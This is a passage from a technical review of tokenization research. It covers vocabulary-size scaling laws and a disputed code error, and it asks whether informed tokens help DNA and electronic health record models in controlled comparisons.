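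Tao and colleagues fitted power laws to the best combinations in their grid of network and vocabulary sizes. The best size grows as C^0.50 for the main network and C^0.42 for the output table, where C is the amount of computation. With a hundred times the computation, the network should be 10 times larger and the table about 7 times larger. The number of entries grows more slowly than the table because the rows also get longer. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32,000 entries, they recommended at least 216,000. When they tested models of about 3 billion parameters, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 at the same computation raised the score on hard school science questions from 29.1% to 32.0%.

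### A disputed line of code

Schaeffer and Koyejo allege that the code released with the law makes a units error when it converts characters into tokens, evaluating f at V/1,000 instead of V. With the published coefficients, f(32,000) is 0.25 tokens per character, or a plausible four characters per token. But f(32) is 0.73, so the code would count almost three times as many tokens as it should. The inflation ranges from about 3.0 times for the smallest vocabulary to 2.6 times for the largest, so the error doesn't cancel out across the runs.

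Refitting the law with the real token counts lowered the estimated best vocabulary size from 35,000 to about 20,000 for a network of 2.87 billion parameters trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The corrected law fit the training losses about as well as the published one, with an R² of 0.968 against 0.972. It also predicted that a vocabulary of 35,000 would do slightly worse than one of 32,000.

Tao and colleagues had trained both of those versions, and the one with 35,000 entries scored 0.6 points higher on average over seven tests. Schaeffer and Koyejo reply that this result gives the law little support. Each vocabulary had a single training run, no gain on any one test was larger than its uncertainty, and the law, with its error included, predicts losses for the two models that differ by only 0.000045 nats per token.

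The corrected optimum is also uncertain. The fit was almost as good when Schaeffer and Koyejo forced the optimum to lie anywhere between 10,000 and 64,000 entries. However, when they repeated the fit 60 times, leaving out one training run each time, the best value always stayed below 32,000. The only reply they discuss, from Limisiewicz, concerned bits per byte, not the fitting code.

Even if they are right about the code, the idea behind the law may still hold. The mistake concerns one of the three methods Tao and colleagues used, a formula fitted to the losses. The arithmetic of the output table doesn't depend on that formula, and a lower optimum at one budget doesn't show whether the optimum rises with the size of the network.

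### Can both laws be right?

Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best token gets shorter as budgets grow, and in byte-pair encoding, shorter tokens mean a smaller vocabulary. Schaeffer and Koyejo write that nobody has explained the contradiction, but Limisiewicz and colleagues offer an explanation in an appendix.

Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that Tao and colleagues could only lengthen tokens by enlarging the output table. In their own models trained with the Llama 3 tokenizer, the main network did 27% of the computation at the smallest size and 93% at the largest. The best vocabulary size may therefore grow with scale simply because the table takes up a smaller share of the computation, and it should stop growing once that share is negligible. Limisiewicz and colleagues also note that byte-pair vocabularies only cover about 3 to 4.5 bytes per token, so an experiment confined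 to that range could miss the point where tokens become too long.

The two studies also evaluated their models differently. Tao and colleagues tested every model on windows with the same number of tokens, so a model with longer tokens saw more text in each window. This favours large vocabularies, because bytes late in a window are easier to predict than early ones. Tao and colleagues also used a different score, the unigram-normalized loss. But the score alone can't explain the conflict, because Tao and colleagues' own runs favoured the largest vocabulary at every model size when measured in bits per character.

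The disagreement makes little practical difference. By the formula for f(V), going from 32,000 entries to 216,000 lengthens the average token only from 3.9 to 4.4 characters. At 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, the compression laws predict that this extra length worsens compression by between 0.0015 and 0.005 bits per byte, depending on the model family. A developer could follow the advice of Tao and colleagues and lose very little by the standards of Limisiewicz and colleagues. Neither group trained a model near 70 billion parameters, so both laws are extrapolations at that size.

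Other evidence somewhat favors larger vocabularies for larger networks, at least among small models. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, a masked diffusion model with 180 million parameters did best with the 32,000-entry tokenizer. At 717 million parameters and 10^20 FLOPs, tokenizers with 50,000 and 128,000 entries caught up with and even overtook it.

*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, a cost study from August 2026, reports a shift in the same direction. The vocabulary with the lowest loss had 16,000 entries among models of about 100 million parameters and 65,000 among models of 1.3 to 2.3 billion. The evidence is thin because the researchers compared only three vocabularies at the larger size, and their losses were within 1% of each other. Those models were also trained on only about 164 million tokens, roughly a tenth of a token per parameter, while the usual rule is 20. The researchers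 call the shift consistent with the law of Tao and colleagues, but the published law gives only about 35,000 entries for a larger network of 2.87 billion parameters.

The study is more useful on how vocabulary size affects a model's speed in use. To produce a token, the processor must read the whole output table from memory, and users answered in the same batch share that reading. With 262,144 entries, scoring the table took 203 microseconds per token for one user and 1.4 for a batch of 4,096. The researchers therefore recommend about 32,000 entries for a model running on a phone and 131,000 to 262,000 for a busy data centre. Their calculations for a batch of 64 give a best size of 131,000 in one place and 524,000 in another, so the exact figures deserve little trust. In this analysis, the best vocabulary size depends on how many people use the model at once, which neither scaling law includes.

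### Do small models rank tokenizers correctly?

Tests on small models can help choose a tokenizer for larger ones only if its advantage doesn't change completely with scale. Lotz and colleagues checked whether it does by training two models with each of six existing tokenizers, one with roughly 350 million parameters and one with roughly 2.7 billion. The small models took about 85% less computing time. The pretraining text was mostly English.

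They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of tokenizer pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six tokenizers make 15 pairs.

| Task | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions in English | 0.33 | 10 of 15 |
| Summaries of English news | −0.07 | 7 of 15 |
| Translation between English and four languages | 0.87 | 14 of 15 |

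The small models predicted the ranking for translation almost perfectly, but for English summaries they did no better than chance. This is probably because their summary scores were so close, all between 36.0 and 37.4, that random variation could change the order.

In translation, the small model with the tokenizer of Aya 23, built for 23 languages, beat the large model with GPT-2's English-centred tokenizer. Their average error scores were 8.7 and 9.6. The large model was about five times the size of the small one, rather than the eight times implied by their labels, because the small model's vocabulary of 256,000 entries brings it to 566 million parameters.

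A tokenizer can keep its rank as models grow while its advantage shrinks. In the small models, translation error was 10.0 with the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and 14.5 with GPT-2's, a gap of 4.5 points. In the large models, the errors were 7.2 and 9.6, a gap of 2.4 points. As a share of the error with GPT-2's tokenizer, the gap shrank much less, from 31% to 25%. Small models may be good for finding the better tokenizer for a new language but poor for predicting how much the choice will matter in larger models.

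### Learned units and pair tables

Vemula and Krishnamurthy found a similar narrowing for tokens that a model learns for itself. The perplexity advantage of their jointly learned units was smaller in larger BERT models. None of those models had more than about 30 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models in use. Hwang and colleagues saw no narrowing in networks of around a billion parameters. Their two-stage H-Net beat the baseline with the GPT-2 tokenizer by 0.013 bits per byte at the smaller of two sizes and by 0.015 at the larger, although the larger baseline was only 1.7 times the size of the smaller.

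The evidence from tables of token pairs is also mixed. In Kocur's tuned comparison on Polish text, a table as large as the network helped a large model less than a small one. Huang and colleagues found that the benefit of over-encoding to a billion-parameter model grew with longer training. These results needn't conflict, because Kocur enlarged the network and Huang and colleagues extended the training. A larger network probably has more room to store common phrases, while a table with millions of rows may keep improving as more text updates its rarer entries.

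## Whether informed tokens win in controlled tests on DNA and medical records

The claim that informed tokens can replace parameters rests mostly on work with proteins, where Banerjee and colleagues had a large library of aligned domains. DNA and medical records are a fair test of whether the idea works elsewhere, because experts know a good deal about both, several groups have put that knowledge into tokens, and other groups have compared tokenizers while holding most other things fixed.

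### Why DNA is a hard case

DNA has only four letters and no spaces. Lindsey and colleagues point out that its signals overlap, nest inside one another and run in either direction. The signals also vary in length. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts out some stretches and splices the rest together. The removed stretches usually start with GT and end with AG, and changing one of those letters can disrupt the splicing. Transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, bind to motifs of 6 to 20 letters and tolerate some mismatches.

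A long token can bury a GT, while single letters keep every one visible.

Byte-pair encoding favours frequent strings and rarely finds the biologically important ones in DNA. Lindsey and colleagues compared a byte-pair vocabulary of 4,096 tokens with JASPAR, a database of transcription factor motifs, and found that only 1.54% of the tokens, about 63, matched a known motif. Exact matching is a strict test because motifs vary, but the figure is low enough to explain why researchers want to choose DNA tokens by hand.

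### Motifs as tokens

*DNAMotifTokenizer* builds most of its vocabulary from 879 vertebrate motifs in JASPAR, which gives the probability of each letter at every position in a motif. For the transcription factor SOX18, the most likely letters at the first six positions are A (60%), A (100%), C (82%), A (100%), A (89%) and T (100%), and no letter reaches 50% at the last two. The researchers drop weak positions at the ends and take the most likely letter at each remaining position, which gives the token AACAAT. They also add the motif as it reads on the opposite strand, ATTGTT. The vocabulary has 901 entries, of which 827 are motifs and the rest are three-letter blocks, single letters and markers.

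A fixed string captures a motif only crudely. If the positions vary independently, only about 44% of SOX18 sites are exactly AACAAT, and the tokenizer splits the others differently. ZEST, the protein vocabulary, instead gives close variants a shared token. A given six-letter string should also occur by chance about 750,000 times in the three billion letters of the human genome, so most AACAAT tokens probably don't mark binding sites.

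The researchers compared their vocabulary with nine byte-pair vocabularies of their own and one from an earlier model, DNABERT-2. They used the same 12-layer network, the same human genome and the same number of training steps and tokens, so the baselines were well matched except that the models may have read different amounts of DNA. They then fine-tuned every model on five sets of tasks. Four of the sets use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which most work on DNA models reports:

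MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN count the incorrect yes and no answers. If 50 of 100 sequences are promoters (the regions where a cell starts reading a gene) and a model correctly classifies 40 of the promoters and 40 of the other sequences, its MCC is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500, or 0.6. Perfect prediction gives 1 and guessing gives 0. Always giving the more common answer can produce high accuracy but not a high MCC.

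| Task set | Motif tokens | Motif tokens, longest match | Best byte-pair vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUE | 0.682 | 0.669 | 0.674 |
| SCREEN | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| DART-Eval (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| Genomic Benchmarks | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.707 |
| Nucleotide Transformer tasks | 0.602 | 0.597 | 0.599 |

According to the abstract, motif tokens "consistently" outperform byte-pair encoding. But they came first on three of the five datasets, by less than 0.01 each time, and lost on the other two by slightly larger margins.

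Even the three wins may come from random tokenization rather than from the motifs. When several motifs fit at one place, the tokenizer normally picks one at random, so the model sees the same DNA cut in different ways. The byte-pair models had no such variation. When the tokenizer always chose the longest motif instead, the scores fell on all five sets, and the motif vocabulary beat every byte-pair vocabulary on only one.

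The baseline's vocabulary may also have been too large. Among vocabularies built on the whole genome, the one with 1,024 entries beat those with 2,048 and 4,096 on every set, and the researchers tried nothing smaller. *In Search of Lost DNA Sequence Pretraining* (2026) reports that byte-pair encoding does best on DNA with only 256 entries.

They also compared byte-pair vocabularies built from the whole genome with others built only from regions with predicted motifs. At 1,024 entries, 415 of the motif-region tokens, about two fifths of that vocabulary, appeared in neither of the other vocabularies of that size. Yet the model with the motif-region vocabulary scored slightly lower than the whole-genome one on all five sets.

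Motif tokens make a model easier to interpret. When the researchers fine-tuned their model to tell three kinds of brain cell apart, most of the tokens that strongly influenced its predictions were motifs, and some matched motifs that biologists had already linked to those cells. *Motif-aware Tokenization of the Genome* (2025) similarly claims only that such tokens preserve predictive power and may help with interpretation and efficiency.

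### Variants as tokens

Medvedev, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *BioToken and BioFM*, went further and gave the tokens information that the plain sequence doesn't contain. As *The DNA dialect* explains, their tokenizer, BioToken, uses separate letters for genetic variants, the places where one person's DNA differs from another's. It also marks where coding regions and transcripts begin and end. They trained their 265-million-parameter model, BioFM, on the genomes of many people.

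Medvedev and colleagues report that BioFM beats leading models at predicting which mutations cause disease and how strongly genes are expressed, while using 100 times less computation than the large genomic models. The models it beat include Enformer, a specialised network trained on laboratory measurements of gene regulation. These comparisons are not matched, because the models differ in architecture, training data and training task. The closest control is the team's ablation, in which the variant letters and the boundary markers both contributed to performance on variant tasks. As with SaProt's structure tokens, someone must first annotate the sequence, so some of the work saved in training is instead done in data preparation.

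### The case for blocks of six letters

A third proposal, splitting DNA into blocks of a fixed length, uses hardly any biology. In *GENERator*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on the same DNA with blocks of one to eight letters and with byte-pair vocabularies of 512 to 8,192 entries. The models had to predict the next 30 letters of a real sequence, where guessing gets 25% right. Six-letter blocks did best. Given about 16,000 tokens of context, the model using them got 43.2% of the letters right, compared with 38.1% for the single-letter model. In the main comparison, byte-pair encoding stayed below 30% at every vocabulary size.

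Wu and colleagues matched the models' architecture, training steps and number of tokens, but not the number of letters. The model with six-letter blocks saw 96,000 letters of context, while the single-letter model saw 16,000, and it also read six times as much DNA in training. They argue that giving the single-letter model the same context would require 36 times as much computation for attention, which is a good practical reason. To check whether context explains the gap, they trained a single-letter Mamba model, which carries a fixed-size summary along the sequence and so avoids attention's quadratic growth in computation. With six times as many letters, it improved only from 37.8% to 38.2%. This suggests that length alone doesn't help much, although a model with a different architecture is a poor substitute for the missing control.

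They attribute the failure of byte-pair encoding to overlapping vocabulary entries. If the next token is GCCT, a model that predicts GCC gets no credit, although all three letters are right. They argue that models that fill in hidden tokens avoid this problem, and that this is why earlier work on such models had favoured byte-pair encoding. This explanation can't be complete, because English vocabularies overlap in the same way and next-token models learn from them very well.

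### Forty models on the same hundred tasks

Each of these groups tested its own tokenizer, whereas Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) had no model of their own in *GENEB*, their comparison of 40 published DNA models on 100 classification tasks. They froze every model and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings. Their main score, macro-MCC, averages the MCC within each of 13 categories of task and then across the categories. This keeps the 30 tasks about chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA from dominating the score.

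To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, the comparison uses 11 pairs of models with the same type of architecture and training data. A positive difference means that the tokenizer listed first did better.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in macro-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding over k-mers, next-token models | 1 | +0.032 |
| Byte-pair encoding over k-mers, models that fill in hidden tokens | 5 | −0.005 to +0.015 |
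| Single letters over byte-pair encoding | 2 | +0.033 and +0.038 |
| Byte-pair encoding over BioToken | 2 | +0.125 and +0.134 |
| Mixed DNA and protein vocabulary over k-mers | 1 | +0.017 |

The standard tokenizers hardly differ. Models with over a billion parameters averaged 0.075 higher than those with under 200 million, about twice the largest gap between standard tokenizers.

The informed vocabulary did worst. BioFM scored 0.342, while a byte-pair model of similar size, also trained on human DNA, scored 0.476. This result seriously weakens the case that BioToken produces a better general model of DNA. It is less relevant to the claims Medvedev and colleagues made, since none of the 13 categories covers the effects of human mutations.

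The pairs are also only loosely matched. Two other models in the benchmark, Omni-DNA-300M and OmniNA-220M, both use byte-pair encoding, predict the next token and were trained on many species, yet they score 0.538 and 0.425. Models with the same type of tokenizer can therefore differ by 0.113, so much of BioFM's 0.134 gap could come from its training recipe. Ledneva and colleagues themselves advise caution about the pairs with unusual vocabularies.

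The two wins for single letters have a similar complication because both belong to one model, MutBERT, which reads each position as probabilities based on how often each letter occurs there in the human population. Much like BioFM, it has domain knowledge in its input, but it keeps one token per letter. Its advantage may come from the population data rather than the short tokens.

GENERator's model with 3 billion parameters ranked first of the 40, at 0.605. Another model of the same size and type, which also reads k-mers, scored 0.063 lower, so GENERator's rank isn't evidence for blocks either. The main known difference is that GENERator was trained on genes and the other model on broader DNA, although this is a single pair.

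Ledneva and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings over all tokens, which they acknowledge may favour some tokenizers over others. In the Amharic experiments, a similar choice reversed the ranking.

### Letters for splice sites, merged pairs for viruses

Averages over 100 tasks can also hide large differences on individual tasks. Lindsey and colleagues trained two small Mamba models on the human genome, one with single-letter tokens and one with byte-pair encoding, and fine-tuned both on 44 tasks with ten random seeds each.

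| Type of task | MCC with single letters minus MCC with byte-pair encoding | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Splice sites | +0.224 | Yes |
| Promoters | +0.029 | Yes |
| Chemical marks | +0.009 | Yes |
| Human or worm | +0.008 | Yes |
| Enhancers (distant switches for genes) | +0.007 | No |
| Transcription factor binding | −0.011 | No |
| Coding or non-coding | −0.029 | No |
| Other regulatory regions | −0.038 | No |
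| Variants of the COVID-19 virus | −0.073 | Yes |

Splice sites depend on two letters in an exact place, which long tokens obscure. The byte-pair model did worse on splice sites despite having 3.9 million parameters to the other model's 1.8 million. Almost all of the extra parameters were in its vocabulary tables. Most of the other tasks may depend on the overall composition of a sequence, which any tokenizer preserves.

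Larger models narrow the splice-site gap. DNABERT-2, which has 117 million parameters and also uses byte-pair encoding, scored 0.835 on these tasks, compared with 0.631 for the small byte-pair model and 0.854 for the small single-letter one. The Nucleotide Transformer, which has 500 million parameters and reads six-letter blocks, scored highest at 0.941. These models also differ in architecture and training data, but the results are consistent with the idea that a large enough network can recover letters from its tokens.

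Caduceus, a small model with 3.9 million parameters and single-letter tokens, matched the larger DNABERT-2 in the benchmark, averaging 0.674 over all the tasks against 0.673. It treats a sequence and its reading on the opposite strand as equivalent, so its biological knowledge is built into the architecture rather than the vocabulary. However, the Caduceus models were among the weakest in GENEB, where the classifier worked from frozen embeddings. Such a small model may need fine-tuning of the whole network to compete.

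*Tokenization to Transfer* (2026) likewise finds that single-letter models often match or beat larger ones that use k-mers or byte-pair encoding. It also compared pretrained models with randomly initialised ones. Pretraining gave modest gains that depended on the tokenizer, and subword models benefited. This suggests that the value of a tokenizer can't be measured separately from that of pretraining data.

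### Blocks for short barcodes

Fixed blocks clearly win on one kind of data, the DNA barcodes that biologists use to identify animal species. A barcode is a stretch of 658 letters from the same gene in every animal. *BarcodeBERT* (Millan Arias, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on about 894,000 barcodes, mostly from insects and their relatives, with several tokenizers and three network sizes. In the hardest test, the model had to identify the genus of a species absent from its training data by finding the most similar known barcode. These are the accuracies, in percent.

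| Network | Four-letter blocks | Eight-letter blocks | Byte-pair vocabulary from 135 species | Best byte-pair vocabulary from barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 78.5 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| 6 layers | 77.0 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| 12 layers | 70.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 67.8 |

The best blocks beat the best byte-pair vocabulary by 8.6 points at four layers, 6.8 at six and 7.1 at twelve. Vocabularies built from the barcodes did worse than a general one built from 135 species, so fitting the vocabulary to the domain didn't help here.

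Millan Arias and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Barcodes are too short to gain much from compression. Related species often differ by single letters, and changing one letter alters only one block but can change how byte-pair encoding splits the letters around it. The researchers also made the blocks less sensitive to shifts by starting them at a random offset during training.

The data also helps, since every barcode covers the same part of the same gene. *In Search of Lost DNA Sequence Pretraining* found the reverse on ordinary genomic DNA, where non-overlapping blocks did significantly worse than both overlapping k-mers and byte-pair encoding. Results on vocabulary size also conflict. Shrinking the vocabulary from 4,096 to 128 entries generally hurt the barcode models, while smaller vocabularies helped in *DNAMotifTokenizer*.

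Extra layers didn't improve the barcode models, so the experiment can't show whether better tokens can replace parameters. On the easier task of naming a known species, nearly every fine-tuned model scored above 99%, whatever its tokenizer.

No fixed tokenizer is best for splice sites, viruses and barcodes alike, which is a problem for a developer who wants one model for all three. *PatchDNA* (2025) is motivated by the same limitation, that existing models can't change the tokenization they began with. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing a tokenizer by letting the model learn its own units.

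### Joining a test to its result

In medical records, unlike DNA, the units are already known because every dated event has a code. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, varied three choices about how to write these events as tokens. They trained one model with each of the eight resulting tokenizations on the records of two million patients at a children's hospital in Toronto.

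1. **Test results.** A high glucose reading can be one token ("glucose, top tenth") or two ("glucose" and "top tenth").
2. **Time.** The model can receive the patient's age in days as each token's position, or read extra tokens that state the gap between events.
3. **Workflow.** A laboratory test can appear once, when the result arrives, or three times, when a doctor orders it, when a nurse takes the sample and when the result arrives.

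All eight models had a main network of 115.6 million parameters. The researchers tested them on 74 predictions about hospital admissions, such as whether a patient would need a transfusion or have an abnormal blood test. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Choice | Better option | Gain in AUROC | Tasks improved, of 74 | Effect on training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
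| Test results | One token | 0.008 | 73 | 39.5% fewer |
| Time | Age as position | 0.007 | 71 | 9.6% fewer |
| Workflow | Include the steps | 0.007 | 64 | 35.6% more |

The gains are small but consistent, and two of the three also save computation. However, the FLOPs estimate leaves out the vocabulary tables, and joint tokens make the vocabulary two to three times larger. Counting the output table would probably reduce the 39.5% saving to about a third.

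Comparing joint and separate tokens is one of the cleanest tests of informed tokens in this literature, because both versions contain exactly the same information. To check whether joint tokens did better because they fit more history into the model's window, Guo and colleagues cut every patient's record to the same number of events instead of the same number of tokens. The results didn't change. When they removed the measured values and kept only the codes, the two versions performed equally well. Adding the values back raised AUROC by 0.009 with joint tokens and didn't raise it with separate ones.

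Guo and colleagues call the cause local binding. A result in the top tenth suggests diabetes if the test is glucose and kidney trouble if it is creatinine, so a model that reads "top tenth" as a separate token must learn its meaning for thousands of tests. Splitting numbers into digit groups from the left causes a similar problem, because the same token has a different value in different numbers. Guo and colleagues expect that a larger model with far more data might learn these combinations, but medical records are scarce compared with text. They tested only one network size, so how quickly the advantage would shrink in larger models is unknown.

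The results on encoding time show that extra tokens can hurt performance. Encoding age as position scored 0.003 higher than giving the model only the order of events, and adding gap tokens scored 0.003 lower. The gap tokens took up space and split up the sequence without giving the model much it could use.

The researchers then applied the frozen models to 13 predictions about adults at a hospital in Boston, where about 70% of events had no entry in the Toronto vocabularies. Joint tokens again had an advantage of 0.008, and the effects of the time and workflow choices were too small to distinguish from zero. The best transferred model scored 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model trained from scratch on the Boston records. This gap was larger than the gain from any of the three choices, though both the missing vocabulary and the change in patients contributed to it.

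### Which results hold across fields

Joint tokens in medical records and motif tokens in DNA both build a known unit into the vocabulary, but only the joint tokens gave a consistent gain. A plausible reason is that the units in medical records are more certain. A test result always belongs to its test, while a string like AACAAT usually isn't a functional motif, and the tokenizer can't tell when it is without looking at the surrounding DNA. ZEST falls between the two because its runs come from alignments but are mostly short. If this explanation is right, informed tokens should work best where the data itself marks the units, and help much less where experts know only where units tend to occur.

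Tokens that add information, by contrast, seem to help mainly on tasks and data close to the source of that information. BioFM's variant letters helped on tasks about variants, but the model did poorly in GENEB. Workflow steps improved predictions at the hospital that recorded them but showed no effect in Boston. This pattern has less to do with tokenization than with the extra data, since MutBERT supplies similar information about variants without changing the length of its tokens.

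Several methods also cut sequences randomly during training. ZEST sometimes takes a shorter match, *DNAMotifTokenizer* picks among matching motifs, and BarcodeBERT shifts the start of its blocks. Only *DNAMotifTokenizer* directly reports how much the randomness helps, and the gain was larger than the motif vocabulary's lead over byte-pair encoding. Future comparisons should also cut randomly when training with the ordinary tokenizer.
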